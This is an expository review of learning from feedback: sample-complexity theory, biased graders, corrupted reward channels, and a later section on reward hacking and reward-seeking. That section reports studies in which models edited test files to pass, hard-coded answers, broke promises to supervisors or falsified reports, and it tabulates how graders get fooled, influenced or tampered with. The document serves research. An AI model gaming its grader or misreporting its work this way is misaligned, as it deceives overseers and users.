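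Much of the disagreement is about how rare a behavior can be before it counts as missing. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, controlled that rarity directly. They trained small models from scratch on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The training algorithm compared attempts within a group, so a group could teach switching only if at least one attempt switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when it was expected to include about 35 such groups.

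When the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions in the original training games, all 90 runs failed, and training made switching even rarer. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs succeeded at the one-in-232 level, almost exactly the number expected from the count. Successful runs usually learned to switch for every tool, including one that a run had never tried switching to during training. So an agent can learn through reinforcement learning to use a skill in a case where it was never rewarded for it, provided it was rewarded for the same skill in other cases.

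If the count carried over to a right answer that appears once in a million attempts, a lab would need about 35 million attempts for a 50% chance of learning it. That is a large extrapolation from models with at most 85 million parameters. Still, it fits with the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which holds that training mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes extending that limit by ordering the training problems.

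All of these experiments on new abilities used a program to check answers and assign rewards, and the results may not carry over to human graders. Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a problem and all are wrong. A program gives every attempt the same score, so an algorithm that compares attempts within the group learns nothing. A person or a reward model will usually prefer some wrong answers to others, so training moves the policy towards the most convincing one. If one attempt is right but looks strange, a program still rewards it, but a person may mark it down, and training then makes answers like it rarer.

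## Which mathematical guarantees still hold?

Human graders violate at least one condition of most classic reinforcement learning theorems, but theorists have proved versions with weaker conditions. The strongest positive result comes from Wang and colleagues, who also used gambles to show that a ranking of outcomes may not determine the best action. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from comparisons with no more experience of its environment than it would need with true rewards.

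### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues put a piece of software, the preference-to-reward interface, between the people and the algorithm. It works like this:

1. It starts with a set of reward functions that might be the true one, and records one episode from a random policy as a baseline.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new episode, the interface calculates how much better than the baseline that episode is according to each function in the set.
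3. If the functions nearly agree, it returns one of their answers and nobody has to judge anything.
4. If they disagree, people compare the episode with the baseline many times. The interface runs the link function backwards to turn the share of wins into a score gap, and returns that.
5. It then discards every reward function that fits the measured gaps badly.

The baseline's own reward remains unknown, which is harmless because it shifts every episode's reward by the same amount.

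In the factory, suppose the owner's reward function is one of two candidates. Both value a day's output from a good machine at 8, but one values a day's output from a worn machine at 2 and the other at 5. When the agent runs a good machine, the interface returns 8 without asking the owner. When the agent runs a worn machine, the candidates disagree, so the interface has to ask the owner to compare the output with the baseline, a day of servicing worth 0. With a logistic link, an owner who values the output at 2 would choose servicing in about 12 of 100 comparisons, and one who values it at 5 would choose it less than once on average. A hundred answers are therefore enough to discard one of the candidates, and the interface never needs to ask about the worn machine again.

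The theorem covers any algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. Call an algorithm $g(\epsilon)$-robust if it still finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best when every reward is wrong by up to $g(\epsilon)$. Combined with the interface, such an algorithm finds an equally good policy after the same number of episodes as before. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of human comparisons is at most proportional to

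$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible score gaps. The number $d$, called the eluder dimension, measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier data can still mispredict a reward function from the set. If the reward is a linear function of known features, $d$ is roughly the number of features.

The main advantage of this formula is that it doesn't depend on the number of episodes. If people had to judge every episode, their workload would grow with the number of episodes the algorithm needs. The usual RLHF approach avoids that by learning the whole reward function beforehand, but Wang and colleagues point out that this requires good data covering every state the policy might reach. If that data isn't already available, collecting it is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement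 learning itself.

The theorem assumes that the initial set contains the true reward function, and that people choose according to a known link function whose slope never falls below $\alpha$. Most problems with human graders violate the first assumption, which requires a single reward function that stays fixed and fits everybody. Changing preferences would be a particular problem for the interface, because it reuses stored answers and may already have discarded the function that describes the new preferences.

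The size of $d$ matters too. If every state-action pair has its own reward, $d$ is about the number of pairs, which is very large for text. There, the result is informative only if a modest number of features determines the score, as in the theorem by Chatterji and colleagues.

### The price of a flat link

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. When one reply is much better than another, nearly everyone chooses it, so improving it further hardly changes that share. The theorem's bound contains the factor $1/\alpha^2$, which grows very quickly with the largest score gap.

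| Score gap | Better reply wins | Slope of the link | $1/\text{slope}^2$ | Comparisons needed to measure the gap to within about 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million | 88,000 |

The last column gives the number of comparisons at which the standard error is 0.5. It grows with $1/\text{slope}$ rather than its square, because one-sided answers also vary less. The theorem therefore overstates how many comparisons it takes to measure a single gap, but a 10-point gap still takes 88,000, which is a lot for one pair of replies. A working program and a broken one could easily be that far apart.

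Later work needs fewer comparisons because it chooses more carefully which replies to compare. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to comparisons with a weak reference policy, the weakness already seen in XPO. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a policy to beat a fixed reference policy, makes the trained policy the next reference, and repeats this about as many times as there are points in the reward range.

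Each stage makes progress even if the opponent is terrible. The best possible reply would beat a terrible opponent almost every time, and training brings the policy's win rate close to that of the best reply. A win rate well above half means the policy is better than its opponent by some minimum amount. At a win rate of 73%, for instance, the policy is one point better, and ten such stages would close a 10-point gap. By the end, the opponent is nearly as good as the best policy, so comparisons fall on the steep part of the curve.

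The number of comparisons then grows as $R^7$ instead of exponentially, where $R$ is the reward range. At $R = 10$ that is 10 million, about one-fiftieth of the 485 million in the table, though the other factors in the two bounds differ. Chen and colleagues assume that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and extend the result to a more general class in an appendix. They also tested their explanation on an 8-billion-parameter model, with a reward model supplying the labels. One version was trained on comparisons between pairs of the current policy's replies, and the other on comparisons between the current policy's replies and the initial policy's. After two rounds, both versions had a win rate of about 87% against the initial policy, which was by then too weak an opponent for the win rate to reflect the difference in their average rewards, −3.35 for the first and −4.09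 for the second.

Two papers from September 2026 go further. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, count the loss from both replies in each comparison. If that total is small, both replies must be nearly as good as the best one, so the gap between them is small and the link is steep. Their algorithm chooses one reply because it has the highest estimated score, and the other because it might be good and plausible reward functions disagree about how it compares. With $d$ features, rewards between $-B$ and $B$, and $T$ comparisons, its regret is at most about

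$$d\sqrt{BT} + \frac{d^2B^2}{\sigma'(2B)^2}$$

where $\sigma'(2B)$ is the slope at the largest possible gap. The flat link now costs a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as $T$ grows. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, reach the same conclusion with an algorithm that picks both replies together. Their bound for linear rewards is about $d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope. They conclude that learning from preferences can be as efficient as learning from direct rewards.

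That is true in the long run, but the fixed term in the bound can be very large. With 10 features and a largest gap of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the fixed term in the bound by Zhang and colleagues is about 1.2 trillion. No learner can lose more than 20 points per round under their definition, so their bound is uninformative until about 60 billion comparisons have been made. The fixed term in the bound by Ben Yahmed and colleagues is about 22 million, and their bound becomes informative after 2.2 million comparisons, which would take one person about 18 years at one comparison a minute. These are worst-case limits, and real performance may be much better. In simulations with 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, the algorithm from Ben Yahmed and colleagues did better than its competitors.

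A KL penalty doesn't remove exponential factors either. For learners that simply follow their current reward estimate, the guarantees in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contain a factor of $e^{\beta}$, and those in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* contain $e^{2\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the optimisation strength. At $\beta = 10$, these factors are about 22,000 and 485 million.

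Theorists can also avoid the flat link by measuring a reply's preference loss, which is ½ minus its chance of beating the best reply, instead of its loss in score. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that the preference loss is at most a quarter of the loss in score and at least the link's smallest slope times the loss in score. A small loss in score therefore guarantees a small preference loss, but using the preference loss to bound the loss in score means dividing by the smallest slope again. A reply 5 points worse than the best has a preference loss of 0.493, and one 10 points worse has a preference loss of 0.49995, so a lab that measured its chatbot this way would barely distinguish bad advice from much worse advice.

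### Guarantees from a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset can't seek out informative comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies this case for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. In a language model, these features might be the outputs of the network with its last layer removed.

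When a reward model is fitted in the standard way, its predictions provably become accurate on the kinds of comparison in the data, but this isn't enough to guarantee a good policy. In an example with four actions, a policy that always picks the action with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

Low average error in a reward model doesn't guarantee low regret for a policy trained on it. Suppose that nearly all of a lab's comparisons are between replies A and B, and that a third reply, C, appears in only one, against A. C is one point worse than A, so it has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best fit gives C the highest score allowed, and the policy chooses it every time. The expected loss is 0.27 points, and a million more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it. As with the invented references, an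 ordinary accuracy test would barely reflect the mistake.

The remedy is pessimism. Zhu and colleagues form the set of all reward functions that are reasonably consistent with the data, value each policy by the least favourable function in the set, and choose the policy with the highest value. One lucky win is consistent with C being much worse than A, so the pessimistic learner avoids it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's loss is at most

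$$\text{constant} \times \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}} \times \text{coverage term}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ is again a lower limit on the slope of the link. The coverage term is large when the data say little about what the best policy does. If one comparison in 10,000 pits C against A and the rest pit B against A, the term for C relative to A is $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. Should C turn out to be the best reply, the lab would need 10,000 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee as if every comparison had included C.

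Zhu and colleagues prove that, leaving the slope aside, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They extend the guarantee to tasks with several steps and to annotators who rank several replies at once. InstructGPT's developers split such rankings into pairs, which the theory permits, but fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently.

The paper also offers a justification for penalties like the KL penalty, although the KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism. The penalty depends on how rarely the base policy writes a reply, so it is the same for two equally unusual replies, even if annotators have judged one a thousand times and nobody has seen the other.

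Like fresh labels, pessimism does nothing about a bias that the annotators share.

### Several graders with a budget for error

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much bias a learner can withstand. In each of $K$ episodes, $M$ sources, which may be annotators, reward models or judge models, compare what the agent did with what a fixed reference policy did. An ideal grader would prefer the agent's episode with probability $p_k^*$, but source $m$ prefers it with probability $p_k^m$. The total deviation of each source has to stay within a budget $\omega$:

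$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|p_k^m - p_k^*\big| \le \omega$$

When the learner knows the transitions, as a chatbot writing a single reply does, regret is at most about $d\,(\sqrt{K/M} + \omega)$ for linear rewards with $d$ features. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about the larger of $\sqrt{K/M}$ and $\omega$. With $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, going from $M = 1$ source to 25 cuts the noise term $\sqrt{K/M}$ from 100 to 20. An average deviation of 0.2 percentage points per episode is then enough to make the bias term $\omega$ as large as the noise term.

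Shi and colleagues prove the part of the lower limit that involves $\omega$ with a simple example. An ideal grader would prefer one of two actions over the reference 55% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every source answers by tossing a fair coin. Over 10,000 episodes each source deviates by at most $10{,}000 \times 0.05 = 500$, so it stays within a budget of 500. However many sources there are, their answers contain no information about which action is better, so a learner picks the worse one half the time on average and loses 250.

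A learner that treats biased labels as noisy can do far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic algorithm's regret grows like $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With a budget of $\omega = 20$ and $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, that is 2,000 instead of 20. Their algorithm prevents this by giving less weight to episodes on which the plausible reward functions disagree strongly, since a biased label does the most damage there. The algorithm needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance, and the guarantee can fail if the true deviation exceeds that limit.

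For agents that use tools, the learner also has to find out how the environment responds. This adds a term to the bound that doesn't shrink with more graders, because 25 grades of the same episode still provide only one episode of data about the environment.

The budget $\omega$ works better for occasional errors than for persistent bias. If every source is off by one percentage point in each of $K$ episodes, $\omega$ is $K/100$, and the average loss can stay around 0.01 no matter how long training runs. In the antibiotics example, 60% of annotators prefer the reply that agrees with the user. If an ideal grader would prefer it only 20% of the time, each comparison of those two replies adds 0.4 to $\omega$, and the guarantee becomes useless. The theorem also measures regret in preference probability, which has the drawback described above. It counts every honest difference in values as an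 error relative to one ideal grader.

### Loss by whose measure?

Except for the theorem about imperfect sources, these guarantees limit the loss as measured by the score that explains the grader's choices. They limit the loss in real quality only if that score tracks quality.

Suppose the grader's score never differs from a reply's real quality by more than $b$. If a policy's average score is within $\epsilon$ of the highest possible, its average quality is within $\epsilon + 2b$ of the highest possible. The $2b$ arises because the grader may overrate the policy's replies by up to $b$ and underrate the best ones by up to $b$. More data and better algorithms reduce $\epsilon$ but not $b$.

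Suppose that correcting the user about antibiotics has a real quality of 1 and agreeing has a quality of 0, but the grader scores correcting at 0 and agreeing at 0.41. A policy that always agrees has no regret by the grader's score, yet loses a full point of quality on every reply. A more efficient learner is worse for users because it finds out sooner that agreeing scores higher. Similarly, when a user sees only an agent's log, the theorem's guarantee for the preference-to-reward interface would still hold, and the interface could lead the agent to hide its errors after fewer comparisons.

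Shi and colleagues measure loss against an ideal grader, but they have to assume a limit on how far real graders deviate from it. Comparisons alone can't establish that limit, so it has to come from other evidence, such as checking a sample of replies against medical references or finding out later what happened to the people who followed the advice.

In the table, a "yes" for a reward model or a checkable reward refers to its own scores, with $b$ still to be added.

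| Classic guarantee | What it needs | Human grader | Frozen reward model | Checkable reward | Weaker result that replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning finds the best policy | A fixed reward, a Markov state, and an agent that tries every action in every state without end | No | Fixed reward, but the agent can't try every text | Same as for a reward model | Convergence to a local optimum, if feedback matches the advantage on average |
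| Some best policy uses only the current state | Rewards and transitions that depend only on the current state and action | Often not, because of moods and memory | Yes, if the state is the whole text | Yes, if the state includes everything the program checks | The same result with the visible history added to the state |
| Average regret shrinks to zero | Rewards that follow the same rule throughout | Not if preferences drift | Yes, until the lab retrains it | Yes, until someone changes the test | An average error that depends on the speed of drift |
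| Regret of about $\sqrt{AT}$ for $A$ actions and $T$ tries | Many more tries than actions | Not for text | Not for text | Not for text | Bounds that depend on the number of features or on coverage |
| Comparisons can replace rewards | One reward function and a known link that is never flat | Only roughly | Not needed, since it gives a score | Not needed, since it gives a score | A fixed cost for the flat link, or a von Neumann winner if no reward function fits |
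| A fixed dataset is enough to find a near-best policy | Data that cover every action well | Rarely | Only where its human data were good | Less important, since a program can check new attempts | Pessimism, which does well if the data cover the best policy |
| More labels average out the errors | Independent errors with no shared bias | No | No, it repeats the same errors | No, a flawed test stays flawed | Regret of about $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$ |

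## Which predicted dangers still apply?

AI safety researchers first described many of their worries for an idealised agent that always finds the policy with the most reward. Such an agent would deceive its grader, or take control of the score, whenever that brought more reward than doing its job. No language model optimises that well, for the same reasons that the classic guarantees fail. But some of the dangers can arise under much weaker assumptions than the guarantees require.

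### When the reward signal is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, make a small change to the Markov decision process. Every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent receives an observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. Ordinary noise averages out over many visits, but the shower reports a reward of 1 every time.

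A human grader can also be a corrupted channel. Everitt and colleagues mention supervisors whom an agent deceives or improperly influences. In the CUDA example, a user who sees only the log can score a hidden failure higher than an accurate error message. The corruption depends on the agent's action, and here it favours the worse one.

The model also assumes a true reward that the channel can distort. Bob's evaluations reverse when he becomes a conspiracy theorist, so somebody has to decide which evaluations are true before calling the others corrupt.

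If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can reliably do well. Suppose a grader scores agreement at 1 and correction at 0. In one possible world, these scores match the true rewards. In another, the true reward is 1 for correction and 0 for agreement, so the grader reverses every score. A chatbot receives the same scores in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 per reply, and it must average ½ or less in at least one of them. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

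Human graders are not that unreliable, but a second result holds even with very little corruption. Suppose an agent can reach 100 states and stay in any of them, high rewards are common, and at most two states have corrupt rewards. The agent can still lose 0.99 per step, whether it maximises observed reward or treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Either kind of agent settles in one state after visiting them all, but it would have seen the same rewards if that state were really the worst and the worst-looking state were really the best.

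The agent is stuck because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues show that it can escape if it can also learn about each state from elsewhere, for example if the robot asks someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. If at most $q$ places give corrupt information, the agent can learn a state's true reward by asking about it from one place known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ places (five if $q = 2$), since most of the answers will then be correct. If it can do this for every state and keep moving between them, its average regret falls to zero.

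By this standard, stories about what people value could work, and so could careful evaluations in a lab where the agent can't interfere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because each action reveals only the relative value of nearby states.

For a chatbot, independent feedback means judgements from people it has had no chance to influence. For example, strangers can rate the transcripts if it has spent months flattering one user, and an engineer can read the whole log if a user saw only the end.

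However, the majority vote works only if the corruption depends on where the agent asks, not on what it asks about. Asking more annotators doesn't correct a bias they share. Everitt and colleagues accept that handling human misjudgement probably requires different assumptions.

A lab that can't get better feedback can optimise less hard, for example by using a quantilising agent, which picks at random from all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. With 100 states, two of them corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.86. At least 14 states exceed it, so the agent has at least a 12 in 14 chance of picking an uncorrupted one and loses at most about 0.26 per step instead of 0.99.

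The KL penalty also limits optimisation, but it applies to individual replies. Suppose the base policy is as likely to write an honest answer as any one of 99 phrasings of a convincing falsehood, and the falsehood scores slightly higher. The trained policy will then give the falsehood at least 99% of the time. A quantiliser that counted all the phrasings as one option would give the falsehood half the time, but somebody would have to specify which phrasings belong together. Everitt and colleagues use a similar example to show that ordinary random exploration doesn't give the same protection.

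### What tampering requires

Tampering means changing the process that produces or records the score. A chatbot that only writes replies for a frozen reward model to score cannot do this, but an agent with command-line access might be able to edit the tests used to grade it.

Models learn to tamper with their grading when they can. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models in four games with built-in loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering and one in which the model evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on programming tasks. Both learned to pass the tests by modifying the files that contained them.

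An ideal reward maximiser would tamper as soon as it could gain by it. A policy that only repeats what has worked before would tamper only if it had tried tampering during training and been rewarded for it, just as the factory agent has to try servicing the machine before it can learn that servicing leads to more reward. If a lab kept the test files out of reach throughout training, it could then be fairly confident that the policy wouldn't edit them later, unless the policy had learned to pursue high scores in general.

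### Does reward become the goal?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to the common view that a trained model tries to get reward. Training makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely, but the score usually isn't part of the text the model reads, and the finished model may not represent it. Højmark and colleagues credit Turner and agree that a model can consistently take actions that lead to high reward without having any concept of reward.

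The convergence theorem for Q-learning supports the common picture only if the agent tries everything. Under that condition, the agent learns a policy that is optimal for the reward, including any reward from tampering. But a policy that never edits its tests never receives reward for doing so, just as a person who knows a drug would feel wonderful but decides never to take it doesn't form a habit.

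Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker, but it still could, because training can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader wants and then doing it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the model that influences its actions. Patterns gain or lose influence through selection, so both sides of the dispute can ask which ones raise the score often enough to spread.

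Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all score about as well as possible in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

Bad behaviour alone can't settle the dispute. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, which concerns what a model does, from reward-seeking, which concerns why it does it.

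| | Acts as intended | Exploits the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reason about reward | Solves a coding task | A boat in a racing game circles for points and never finishes |
| Reasons about reward | Doesn't hard-code the test answers, because a grader would probably notice | Hard-codes the answers, because it expects a higher score |

While graders reward what people want, the two models in the middle column behave identically. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader without shifting its beliefs about what people want in the same direction. A reward-seeker should then change its behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning helps but isn't enough, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

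### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran this test by fine-tuning models on invented documents. In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's automated code grader gave higher scores to list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users preferred explicit loops. The other version swapped the two preferences. About 4,600 documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, covered each preference. They described only these preferences and never showed a model responding to them, so the model had no example to imitate.

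The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, they measured

$$R(\text{grader wants comprehensions, users want loops}) - R(\text{grader wants loops, users want comprehensions})$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to give both the grader's and the users' preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's could reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing.

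To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other tests, the model that should have favoured users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers blame that model's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

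They then examined four checkpoints (saved versions) from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When neither party was the grader, their preference for one over the other changed much less. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

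The same method can measure honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. The documents say either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
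|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before reading any documents, so the notable change is the drop to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This drop occurred even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

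The researchers also tested the two models that had learned to edit their test files. On short Python tasks, reward-hacking training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that training taught them something broader.

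Højmark and colleagues list several limits. The tasks were mostly short and simple, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family. Fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the models didn't always recall the documents when it mattered. Differences between the documents could also favour one party, though this wouldn't explain a change between checkpoints. Something nobody tested, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the models more than the grader does.

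vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, since it could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. Still, the failed replication is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the effect seen in o3.

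Other evidence comes from recent models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, gives the example of models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and attributes the break-in to reward-seeking because training had surely never rewarded one.

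### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, developed a separate theory that leads to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait. For the best policy under a KL penalty, an equation of this kind follows from the earlier formula. If a share $p$ of replies has some trait, then

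$$\frac{dp}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait},\, r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the current average scores of replies with and without the trait. This is the covariance rule for sycophancy, applied to one small increase in optimisation strength at a time.

If a model first works out what the grader will check in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts score one point higher than the rest, their share rises to 60% at an optimisation strength of 5. The habit doesn't have to be rewarded directly, because it spreads along with the high-scoring replies it produces. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in real training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise found that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage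 under the reward helped predict how common it would become.

A rough calculation shows how variety in the tasks could matter. Suppose a lab divides a total optimisation strength of 15 equally among $N$ kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which earns 3 points but works nowhere else. The general habit of working out what the grader wants earns only 1 point, but it works everywhere, and practice on one kind carries over to the others. Training multiplies the weight of each trick by $e^{45/N}$ and the weight of the general habit by $e^{15}$. In the table, each trick starts out 10,000 times as common as the general habit.

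| Kinds of task, $N$ | Share of the general habit, compared with the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 99.5% |

In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can similarly make reward-seeking dominate, even when it starts out very rare.

But sincerely trying to do what people want also works everywhere, so variety favours it over narrow tricks too. With a perfect grader, the two strategies would score the same. Reward-seeking scores higher only where the grader rewards something people didn't intend. If that happens in 5% of tasks and is worth 2 points each time, reward-seeking scores an average of 0.1 points more per task. At an optimisation strength of 15, its odds relative to sincerity rise by a factor of about 4.5, and at 50 by a factor of about 150. Fixing the grader's mistakes therefore weakens the pressure towards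 reward-seeking, even if the training is just as varied. It doesn't remove reward-seeking that has already developed, since a reward-seeker would score as well as a sincere model under the improved grader.

### What learning to cheat does elsewhere

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) showed that rewarding a model for cheating on one kind of task can also affect its behaviour on others. According to Højmark and colleagues, models that learned overt reward-hacking behaved worse on prompts unlike those in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training didn't reward the wider bad behaviour.

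One explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. If so, a lab could help by making the rewarded and requested behaviour match. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. Højmark and colleagues report that this reduces the problem but can still lead to bad behaviour in other situations.

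A person who gives high scores to flattery also rewards something nobody intended, so the same process could happen with human graders. However, experiments on overt cheating don't show how strong it would be. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely hard-code test answers and play down problems to score well, although their misaligned behaviour is still somewhat incoherent.

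### Which grader carries which danger?

In the table below, fooling means earning a higher score than the work deserves, and influencing means changing a person in a way that raises later scores. A model can be reward-seeking only if it can predict what its grader rewards and has benefited from such predictions in training. Most of the direct evidence for reward-seeking comes from automated graders of code, so the entries for human graders are more speculative.

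| Grader | Fooling arises if | Influencing arises if | Tampering arises if | Reward-seeking arises if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live user | The user can't see or check the work | Training counts the same user's later ratings | The agent can affect which conversations get ratings | The conversation reveals what wins this user's approval |
| Annotator | The annotator lacks time, knowledge or the full record | The reply persuades them as they read, or they grade later rounds | The agent can reach the system that stores the grades | The policy can predict annotators' shared tastes or guidelines |
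| Frozen reward model | The policy finds text that the model overrates | The score counts later turns, which depend on the user | The agent can alter the model's files or its reported score | The policy can predict the model's preferences, including its mistakes |
| Judge model | The judge gives credit for superficial features | A person supplies later messages or ratings, or the judge remembers earlier answers | The agent can edit the rubric or the verdict, or grades itself | The policy can infer the rubric |
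| Checkable test | The test covers only part of the task | A person's later actions affect the result of the test | The agent can edit the test or the program that runs it | The task gives clues about the test, and using them pays across many tasks |
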